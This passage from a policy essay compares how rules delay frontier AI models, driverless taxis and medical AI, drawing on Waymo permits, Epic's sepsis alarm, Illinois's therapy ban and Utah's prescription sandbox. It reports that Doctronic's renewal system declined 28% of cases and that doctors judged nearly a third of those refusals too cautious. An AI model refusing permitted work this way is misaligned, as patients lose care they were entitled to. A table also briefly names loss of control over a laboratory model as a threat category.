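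Competition is the most serious difficulty. The best open-weight model came from a Chinese company that a US law might not reach, and it was only 93 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure. If each wait delayed American developers by 30 days, three waits would use up almost all of that lead. Amodei's plan would be much safer if other countries adopted a similar rule, but persuading them could take longer than the lead lasts.

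David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the December 2026 Axios article *AI leaders beg*. Anthropic would find it easier than a start-up to pay for evaluators and assessments. But the wait would mostly burden companies that already have much stronger models, so this criticism applies better to the rest of the plan. Voluntary coordination also has legal problems. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. A law that applied to every developer would presumably avoid that problem.

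Regulators would also have to define "much stronger". A developer could release many small improvements, none of which would count on its own, or choose tests that make a new model look only slightly better. Inspectors would have to check internal computer records to know whether anyone had used the model early.

It is also unclear whether a wait of 60 to 90 days is long enough. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so there would be plenty of time to run existing tests, but not enough to build a test like AISI's hardest network or to repair thousands of flaws in other people's software. The wait could help evaluators decide whether a model is safe to use inside the company, but society would need much longer to prepare for its release.

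### Which harms need only one user

Harms such as political bias grow with the number of people exposed. For a catastrophe that a single person could cause, the important figure is the chance that at least one person does it. If each of n people independently has a probability q of causing it in a given year, that chance is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q is one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.02% a year with 200 users, 63% with a million, and almost 100% with ten million. Limiting access can therefore reduce the risk a great deal even when a single user could cause the catastrophe, especially if the developer chooses people who are unlikely to misuse the model. But once a capability is in wide use, it is mostly too late to prevent the catastrophe this way. The formula also counts everyone who could use the model, whether or not they would benefit from it economically.

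| Harm | What makes it grow | When protection has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias, or chatbots' effects on teenagers | Number of people and hours of use | As use spreads |
| Ordinary cybercrime | Number of attackers and of poorly protected systems | Before attackers can get capable models cheaply |
| A catastrophic attack | Chance that at least one attacker succeeds | Before anyone dangerous has access |
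| Loss of control over a model inside a laboratory | The model's abilities and what its developer lets it do | Before internal use begins |

Rules based on adoption suit the harms in the first row but come too late for those in the last two. For those, regulators need capability tests or an early proxy for capability, such as training compute. Cybercrime falls in between, because one attacker can do serious damage but the total damage depends on how many attackers there are and how many organisations have neglected their security.

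The same model can belong in more than one row, so Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos is useful. A regulator could allow wide use of Fable and watch for resulting harms, while requiring strict checks on everyone who receives Mythos. This would work only as long as Fable's safeguards hold and no open-weight model offers the same abilities without safeguards.

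## Self-driving taxis and the permits that set their spread

A passenger needs only a phone and the fare to use a driverless taxi. There is nothing to learn and no output to check, so anyone who already takes taxis could benefit from the first ride if the fare is similar. The limits on the spread of these taxis therefore come mostly from the companies that run them and the governments that license them. The effect of the law is also unusually easy to study, because Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest American service, uses much the same technology in states with very different rules.

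### What California requires

Two state agencies share the job. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive themselves on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules that the DMV adopted in April. Together with the CPUC's requirements, they give a company with ordinary-sized cars four steps to complete:

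1. It tests the cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, who can take over.
2. It tests them for another 50,000 miles without one.
3. It applies to the DMV for a deployment permit and submits a "safety case", a document that sets out the evidence that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.
4. It applies to the CPUC for a driverless deployment permit, which lets it charge fares. For this it needs insurance and a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how people find the right car and what happens if someone threatens them.

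During testing, the company can carry passengers under a pilot permit but can't charge them, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

The DMV has a lot of discretion at the third step. It must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The mileage requirement is easy to meet by comparison. A fleet of 2,000 cars would cover 100,000 miles in a day if each drove 50. American roads have roughly one death for every 80 million miles, so a test of that length can expose a badly flawed system but can't show that a good one is safer than a human driver.

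A permit covers particular places, types of road, speeds and weather. To expand, Waymo has needed approval from the DMV and then from the CPUC. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates.

| Area | DMV approval | Application to the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days at the CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before the application | Dec 12, 2022 | Aug 10, 2023 | 241 |
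| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | Jan 11, 2024 | Jan 19, 2024 | Mar 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | Mar 17, 2025 | Mar 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| More of northern and southern California, and a new vehicle | Nov 21, 2025 | Jan 28, 2026 | Aug 14, 2026 | 198 |

The CPUC approved Waymo's latest expansion almost nine months after the DMV did, though Waymo took 68 days of that time to apply. In May, CPUC staff asked for more information about children riding alone and about passengers' safety during disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had protested that the cars could block trams and hurt the taxi trade, and had argued that cities should have a say. Staff set the protest aside because they could consider only whether the passenger safety plan met the existing rules.

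Cities therefore have little power over where the cars go, but airports can refuse them. CPUC's draft rules, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), would have required CPUC staff to approve each airport service as well. According to Hale's *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (2026), the commissioners later voted 5–0 to let driverless taxis serve airports and dropped that requirement.

Cars without steering wheels also need federal permission. Amazon's Zoox received it in July 2026 for up to 2,500 vehicles over two years, but still needed state and local approval before charging for rides (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). Waymo holds the only active driverless deployment permit on the CPUC's list, *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*.

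### Where the cars are

According to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026. The company doesn't publish the size of each fleet, so the table gives Bloomberg's estimates for the ten largest, as reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Areas are converted to square miles and rounded. Most of the figures are minimums.

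| Area | Cars | Square miles served |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 1,200 | 330 |
| Los Angeles | 900 | 120 |
| Phoenix | 500 | 350 |
| Austin | 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | 200 | 100 |
| Miami | 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | 50 | 60 |
| Houston | 50 | 50 |

In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week across Los Angeles, San Diego, the Bay Area, Nashville and Orlando, according to Fred Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

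Exact ride counts are available only for California, because the CPUC requires companies to report them. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its roughly 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles averaged around 24 rides each per day. Across all its cities, Waymo had passed 20 million rides by August and was aiming for a million a week by the end of the year, according to Electrek (2026). California accounted for about 357,000 a week in September.

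### Texas and New York

Texas regulates the same cars much more lightly. A 2017 state law stopped cities from making their own rules for self-driving vehicles. Senate Bill 2807 of 2025 requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless service, but they can get it largely by stating in writing that their cars obey traffic law, carry insurance, record data and can stop safely if the system fails. Texas has no equivalent of California's separate decision about fares.

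New York has kept driverless taxis out. The city gave Waymo a six-month testing permit in 2025, but testing autonomous cars there also requires state approval, and no commercial service has followed. In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to change state traffic law for areas outside New York City (IT之家, *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望*, 2026, a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting). In June, Popa attributed the company's failure in the city to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions (*New York City has defeated Waymo*, 2026). In September, a Waymo-backed group that includes a former state motor vehicles commissioner began a new campaign (Jefferson, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*, 2026).

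Tesla's Cybercab shows that the need for a permit can depend on a legal definition. In September, the company launched a taxi service in six cities in Texas and Florida using Cybercabs without steering wheels. In New York, the Cybercabs had a steering wheel and a person behind it (Khalifeh (2026), in *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City*). City officials said Tesla was testing a "supervised" system, which needed no permit (Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*). Tesla could therefore gain experience on the same streets where Waymo had gone through a long approval process. The law may not be the only reason for the person at the wheel, since the cars may not have been able to drive there alone.

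### What else slows them down

Some driving conditions are still difficult. Waymo's approval in California covers day and night, rain, fog and hail, but excludes widespread snow or ice. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of its cars stopped at dark traffic lights, some of them waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do. Waymo told the CPUC that it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand during the worst of the outage. New York and Boston are hard to compare with Phoenix because they have snow as well as different rules. Denver, where Waymo now operates a few dozen cars, should provide better evidence this winter.

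A company also has to map each city and pay for depots, charging and local staff before it earns anything. These costs give the operator an adoption threshold even when the passenger hardly has one. In an invented example, running a service in a city costs $5 million a year, not counting the cars. Each car costs $25,000 a year and gives 24 rides a day, earning $5 per ride after cleaning, electricity and remote support. That comes to $43,800 a year, or $18,800 after the cost of the car, so the company needs 266 cars to break even.

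| Change | Yearly contribution per car | Cars needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18,800 | 266 |
| Permits add $500,000 a year to fixed costs | $18,800 | 293 |
| Each car costs half as much | $31,300 | 160 |
| A worker rides in each car 16 hours a day at $20 an hour | −$98,000 | Never breaks even |

The last row explains why companies fight bills that require a human on board much harder than they fight paperwork. A permit is mostly a fixed cost, which a large fleet can absorb. An on-board worker adds the same cost to every car, so the company would still pay the wage that automation was meant to save. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Boston city councillors proposed a similar requirement for autonomous vehicles in 2025. Such a requirement makes sense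 as a temporary stage of testing, but making it permanent would remove most of the economic reason for driverless taxis, however safe they became.

Labour groups have also tried to influence permits directly. Uber and Lyft drivers and public employees rallied outside the CPUC in October 2026 to demand more local control, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. Such protests haven't stopped Waymo in California, where the state decides. In New York, the city and the state can each refuse a permit, so opponents need to persuade only one of them.

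Uber and Waymo also spent more than $15 million lobbying New York officials in the first half of 2026, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026). But an Uber-backed group campaigning to change insurance law reported spending $12.7 million, so most of the money probably had little to do with driverless cars.

### How much the law explains

Strict permits do not appear to be the main obstacle to driverless taxis, since California has stricter permits than Texas but more of the cars. San Francisco and Los Angeles are estimated to have more than half of Waymo's cars, and over four times as many as Austin, Dallas and Houston combined. The R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* repeats the state's reputation for slow permitting, but Waymo is based there and the state has large, rich markets for taxis, which evidently outweighed the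 extra paperwork.

The delay is easiest to measure in San Diego. Waymo began opening its service to the public there around September 1, 2026, less than three weeks after the CPUC approved it, so the company had probably been waiting for the approval. It opened in Denver and Tampa at the same time. By mid-October anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could order a ride, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). California's requirement for a second approval may have delayed service in San Diego by some months, but by no more than the nine months since the DMV's decision.

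The same approval also covered Sacramento and the rest of the Bay Area. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reports that Waymo said it wouldn't launch everywhere at once. From August, the supply of cars, local preparation or expected demand limited expansion in those places, rather than the permit.

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 but couldn't charge for them in San Francisco until August 2023. It applied for permission to charge there only in December 2022. California's rules already allowed driverless deployment by then, since a competitor, General Motors' Cruise, had received the state's first permit for it in June 2022. San Francisco's hills, crowds and narrow streets probably explain much of Waymo's delay.

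In New York, by contrast, no amount of preparation has been enough to get permission. Even with permission, Waymo might have only a small fleet there, particularly in winter, but it has none because of the law. The evidence from these cities suggests that stricter permit rules delay a launch by months, while having no way to get a permit can keep a service out indefinitely.

### Are the cars safer?

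The best published study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025). It covers Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas. The researchers estimated the human rates from police reports and adjusted them to match where Waymo's cars drive.

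| Type of crash | Reduction per mile |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 92% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 82% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% |
| Crashes with suspected serious injury or death | 85% |

These differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers work for Waymo, but they used crash reports that federal regulators require and publish, so outsiders can check much of the analysis. The estimate for serious crashes is the least precise because there were so few. At the average American rate, 56.7 million miles of driving would result in less than one death, so the study can't show how much the cars reduce the risk of fatal crashes. It also leaves out motorways.

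The result also depends on the comparison group, since the human drivers in the study include people who were drunk or driving old cars without modern safety features. That comparison is appropriate if driverless taxis replace average driving, but they would compare less favorably with sober taxi drivers in new cars.

Empty miles also reduce the safety benefit per trip. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. If a driverless taxi's serious crash rate per mile is 85% lower than a private car's, but it drives two miles to carry someone one mile, the trip reduces expected serious crashes by 70% instead of 85%. Empty miles reduce the benefit less if the ride replaces an ordinary taxi, which also drives empty between customers.

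### The price of waiting

If these results hold in New York, keeping the cars out leads to injuries they would have prevented. Suppose 2,000 driverless taxis would each drive 100 miles a day there, or 73 million miles a year in total, and that human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles. If the taxis replaced the same number of human-driven miles, an 85% reduction in the crash rate would prevent about 12 serious crashes a year. If the taxis were empty for half their miles and their passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, they would prevent about five. Even that may overstate the short-run effect on crashes nationally, because Waymo has a limited number of cars, and those it can't use in New York may prevent crashes in another city.

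The argument for caution is that a company had to put many cars on the road before anyone could measure their safety, and staged permits limit the damage if the results are bad. In August 2023, Cruise and Waymo received permission on the same day to expand their paid services in San Francisco. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. Passengers had liked the service, and counting them would not have revealed the danger. Since April 2026, the DMV has also been able to limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, so it can restrict one operator without shutting it down.

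Permits can also force companies to reveal harms to people who never ride in the cars. Passengers have no reason to consider these harms, such as a delayed ambulance, when deciding whether a ride is worth the fare. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected to Waymo's 2023 approval because the CPUC hadn't investigated the reports it had of almost 600 incidents in which driverless cars disrupted the streets. The CPUC later adopted its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, which requires more detail about incidents and stopped vehicles. From 2028, California will also allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

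Staged permits account for only part of the safety evidence. Much of Waymo's early driving took place in Arizona under lighter rules, and the crash reports come from a federal order that applies in every state. A state could therefore require detailed reporting without California's two rounds of approval. The stages give regulators a chance to stop while the fleet is still small, which is also the appeal of economists' models in which society adopts a technology gradually to learn about its harms.

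That chance was more valuable in 2020 than it is now, at least in dry cities with wide streets. New York can learn much from the tens of millions of miles driven elsewhere, but not how the cars would handle its own snow, double-parked lorries and crowded crossings. To find that out, the city would have to allow some driverless cars. It could permit a small fleet, limit where and in what weather it operates, and then expand or withdraw permission according to the results.

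## Medical AI: approval, payment and bans

Few doctors might use a medical AI product even if it works, patients want it and the company has permission to sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the company may sell the product as a medical device. Insurers, including the public Medicare programme, decide whether to pay for its use. State licensing laws reserve some tasks for qualified people, which can remove the saving that made the product attractive, just as requiring a worker in every driverless taxi can.

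### Authorised but rarely billed

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 the year before, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None of the listed devices uses generative AI, so the chatbots that people ask about their health have reached the public without FDA approval. The devices are concentrated in specialties that rely on images, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

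According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, 96% of the 1,247 devices on an earlier version of the list came through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This is sensible for a slightly better version of a known product, but it doesn't usually require proof that either version makes patients healthier. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, for only 34 devices. Researchers had tested just three on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmission to hospital. That is very few, even though some devices only sharpen an image or measure part of the heart, and a trial that counts deaths would be excessive for those.

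A hospital deciding whether to buy such a device therefore has little evidence of its benefits and may not be able to charge for using it. To bill an insurer, an American doctor normally reports a numbered code for the service, and most AI tools have no code of their own. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) covers claims from January 2018 to June 2023, by which time the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices. Only two uses had passed 10,000 claims: assessing coronary artery disease and detecting diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes can cause. These figures show that insurers rarely paid separately for AI, but they are old and don't measure its overall use, because they leave out tools that hospitals pay for from their own budgets.

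*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found from survey data that 65% of hospitals used AI or other predictive models in 2023. Of those, 79% used models from the company that supplied their electronic records. These models come with software the hospital already has, so it needs no new supplier or billing code. Many of them also come into clinical use without FDA review.

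Payment matters most when the benefit goes to someone other than the buyer. Suppose equipment to screen diabetic patients for eye damage costs a clinic $15,000 a year plus $20 per test. If insurers pay $45 per test, the clinic breaks even at 600 tests a year. If they pay $30, it needs 1,500. If they pay nothing, the clinic loses money on every test, even if the tests save many patients' sight. An insurer can therefore change how many tests clinics across a whole specialty need to break even, without any law on AI.

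Paying too readily is also a problem, because at $45 the clinic earns the same $25 whether or not a test changes anyone's treatment. Lunde blames the shortage of trials partly on poor financial incentives. Insurers could improve these incentives by paying provisionally while the manufacturer collects evidence on patients' health, though this would be easier for large manufacturers than for small ones.

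### Epic's sepsis alarm

Epic's sepsis predictor shows what can go wrong when hospitals adopt a tool that nobody outside the company has had to test. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a reliable warning could save lives by allowing earlier treatment. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the predictor on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, when hundreds of US hospitals were already using it.

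| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The predictor missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. When an alert was right, doctors had often noticed the sepsis already. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the tool could have improved treatment for at most 7% of all the patients with sepsis. Staff would have had to respond to almost 7,000 alerts, and people who have answered many false alarms may be slower to answer a real one.

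Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the model to their own patients first. If so, a hospital couldn't rely on the accuracy Epic had reported from elsewhere. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues later found that the predictor did little or no better than chance when they counted only its scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected infection.

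Wong and colleagues tested the predictor on records the hospital already had. Requiring a similar test at each hospital before it turned on the alerts would probably have delayed adoption by months and put no patient at risk. Such tests would also have been more useful than a trial at one famous hospital, because the predictor's accuracy depended on where it was used.

In 2022 Epic overhauled the model, making it rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. In guidance that year, the FDA treated software that warns of urgent conditions such as sepsis as a medical device, and in 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis. But Nong and colleagues found that only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, so the rest could have repeated Michigan's experience without knowing it.

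### Illinois bars AI therapists

Illinois took a much stricter approach to psychotherapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes a session. The therapist may not let AI:

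- make therapeutic decisions on its own
- communicate with clients as a therapist would
- detect clients' emotions or mental states
- write treatment plans that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved.

The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy.

The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the bill, and the American Psychological Association had urged federal regulators to investigate chatbots that present themselves as therapists. They argue that a human therapist has training, must keep clients' secrets and can lose a licence for doing harm. They also worry that chatbots designed to keep people talking will agree with a user when a therapist would challenge them, which is a serious danger for someone who is delusional or suicidal.

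At first, the law mainly affected products made for mental health. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that Ash, a therapy app, had blocked users in Illinois and told them that the law didn't affect the unregulated chatbots it was meant to control. Another app, Earkick, stopped calling its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and started calling it a "chatbot for self care". ChatGPT could stay in Illinois because OpenAI doesn't sell it as therapy. A company can therefore avoid the ban by changing how it describes a product, without making the product safer.

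### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets the state set aside a rule for one company while the state studies the results. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement with a company lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it up to twice, by a year each time. Utah's first medical agreement allows a system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions. Fortune (2026) reported that state officials hope this will cut costs, prevent patients from running out of medicine and relieve doctors, especially in rural areas.

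A patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and pays $4. Few patients would need an insurer's help to pay that, so payment hardly restricts use of the service. The system can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. If a case is complicated or the information conflicts, it must refer the patient to a doctor.

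Doctronic's doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). They check the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone. After that, the system works alone and doctors review random samples. The original agreement required only 250 checks across all medicines. Doctronic must also report to the state every month and have malpractice insurance that covers AI, and a licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription.

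Like California's test miles for driverless cars, 250 checks can reveal common mistakes but are likely to miss rare ones. If the system made a dangerous error in 1% of cases, and doctors always recognised it, they would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one in 250 checks. If it made one in every 1,000 cases, the chance would be 22%. The next 1,000 checks would raise the chance to 71%, but doctors would do those checks after the patients had received their prescriptions.

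The company's early results look good. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them approved the renewal. The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had not approved, so a second opinion could only raise the figure.

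Later figures, which Doctronic reported to the state and journalists obtained, are less encouraging. From January to September, the system completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to Nonalgorithmic. Two reviewing doctors both disagreed with the AI in 13 renewals that raised safety concerns, which would be roughly 2% if they had reviewed about 600 renewals. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state. The system completed so few requests that it can't yet have saved doctors much work, particularly while they were still checking its decisions.

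The system's caution explains part of this. It declined to renew in 28% of the early cases, and doctors thought 31% of those refusals were too cautious. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would make the service more useful, but doctors should then repeat at least some of the earlier checks, because those were done before the adjustment.

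### Doctors' objections and the state's reply

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and other drugs, and that patients who keep renewing without one could spend years on a poor treatment. They also objected that they had heard about the agreement only after the service began.

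In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused to suspend the renewal program because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. They added that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch and that patients must still see a doctor regularly. Their response addressed the immediate safety concern but not what should happen once doctors stop checking each case. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

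Some medicines on the list, including levothyroxine for thyroid problems, require blood tests for safe use. Jaiswal and colleagues, in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article summarised by Nonalgorithmic, point out that public documents don't show that the system can see test results or doctors' notes. A rule that sends difficult cases to a doctor can't work if the system lacks the information that makes a case difficult. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the information available to the system with what doctors usually know when they renew a prescription. That is the right comparison, since a busy doctor may also approve a renewal without looking up the last blood test, though a doctor who is unsure can usually check.

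It is also unclear how easily an injured patient could get compensation. Jaiswal and colleagues report that Doctronic's terms of service limit damages, require private arbitration and say that the service does not create a doctor-patient relationship. The state's FAQ says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The State of Utah's presentation to the board, *Healthcare AI*, lists changes to the terms "to clarify liability", so officials evidently saw a problem too.

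A state can suspend only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether such systems are medical devices that need FDA permission. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic regards its system as practising medicine, which states regulate, and that its executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA. According to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's permission may therefore be enough in practice, but only while the FDA holds that position.

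Utah has gone further with a pilot that began in autumn 2026, in which a system from Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for mild acne, using only creams and other skin treatments. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 500 daily after the AI has issued them, and then checks a weekly sample. The state had about 40 other proposals to consider. It is also considering permanent regulation, including a system in which an AI, like a new doctor, would train and complete a supervised "digital residency".

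| | Illinois | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Psychotherapy | Renewing existing prescriptions |
| What AI may do | Support a licensed therapist | Renew about 190 medicines, in stages |
| Who has permission | Nobody without a licensed therapist | One named company per agreement |
| Main control | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation | Doctors' checks, monthly reports, cancellation |
| Evidence it produces | None required | Agreement with doctors, safety concerns |

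The two states regulate different activities, so the table doesn't show that one is generally stricter. A prescription renewal usually has a right answer that another doctor can check, whereas nobody can easily tell from one conversation whether therapy is working. Utah allows therapy chatbots, but its 2025 law requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what they do with personal information.

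### What people do without a licensed service

Many people already ask general chatbots for help that professionals would otherwise provide. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. About 13% of them, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those who had, 93% said it helped. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that about seven in ten of these conversations took place outside normal clinic hours.

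These figures show that anyone who loses access to a specialised app can use a chatbot instead. They don't have to evade a block to do so, unlike the Italians who got around their country's block on ChatGPT in 2023. The figures don't show that bans drive people to chatbots, since most of this use takes place where no ban applies.

People may overestimate how much chatbots help. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where to seek care. Given the cases directly, the language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group that used other sources such as search engines. The people using the models often left out important details or didn't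 follow good advice. The models tested are now out of date, but newer ones would still depend on what users tell them.

Emotional crises are the most worrying case. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them may have had nobody else to talk to, and others may have put off calling someone who could help. The number alone can't show whether ChatGPT prevented more deaths than it contributed to.

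The evidence is better for a chatbot that researchers designed for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Among users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, much more than in a control group waiting for access. Staff watched the conversations and could step in, so the result may not hold for an unsupervised app. The researchers also didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist. But the trial gives a reason to distinguish between a tested treatment and a chatbot that only discusses feelings. Illinois's law makes it hard to offer either as therapy, while general chatbots remain available.

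Federal approval can have the same effect. Woebot, an older therapy chatbot that used scripted replies, had served about 1.5 million people when it closed in June 2025. Its founder mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. A company that offers a general assistant can reach the same patients without claiming to treat depression, so it doesn't have to pay for the evidence that claim requires.

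### Comparing harm prevented with care forgone

A regulator has to compare the AI with what patients would get without it, which may be a good doctor, a hurried one or nobody. Suppose 10,000 people ask an AI to renew a blood pressure medicine, and 8% of them would otherwise go without it for a while. If one in 200 of these gaps leads to serious harm, the service prevents four cases. If the AI wrongly renews 2% of the prescriptions and one in 100 of those mistakes causes serious harm, it causes two. The service does more good than harm on these invented figures, but it would do more harm than good if only 3% would otherwise have gone without their medicine.

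Utah has measured mistakes but not gaps in treatment. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. His company profits if officials believe this. The 30% also includes people who can't afford the medicine, and a cheap renewal wouldn't help them much. The state should find out how many of Doctronic's patients had already run out of pills when they asked for a renewal.

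Professional bodies also have an interest in the outcome. All 11 members who signed the Utah board's letter are doctors or physician assistants, whose colleagues earn money from appointments that automated renewals could replace. Critics argue that licensing rules in general raise prices and limit supply. That interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but doctors are also most likely to know what a short appointment uncovers. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that he often finds patients' health has changed after six months. If he is right, automating renewals would miss some problems that an appointment would have revealed, and checking the AI's decisions wouldn't reveal all of them.

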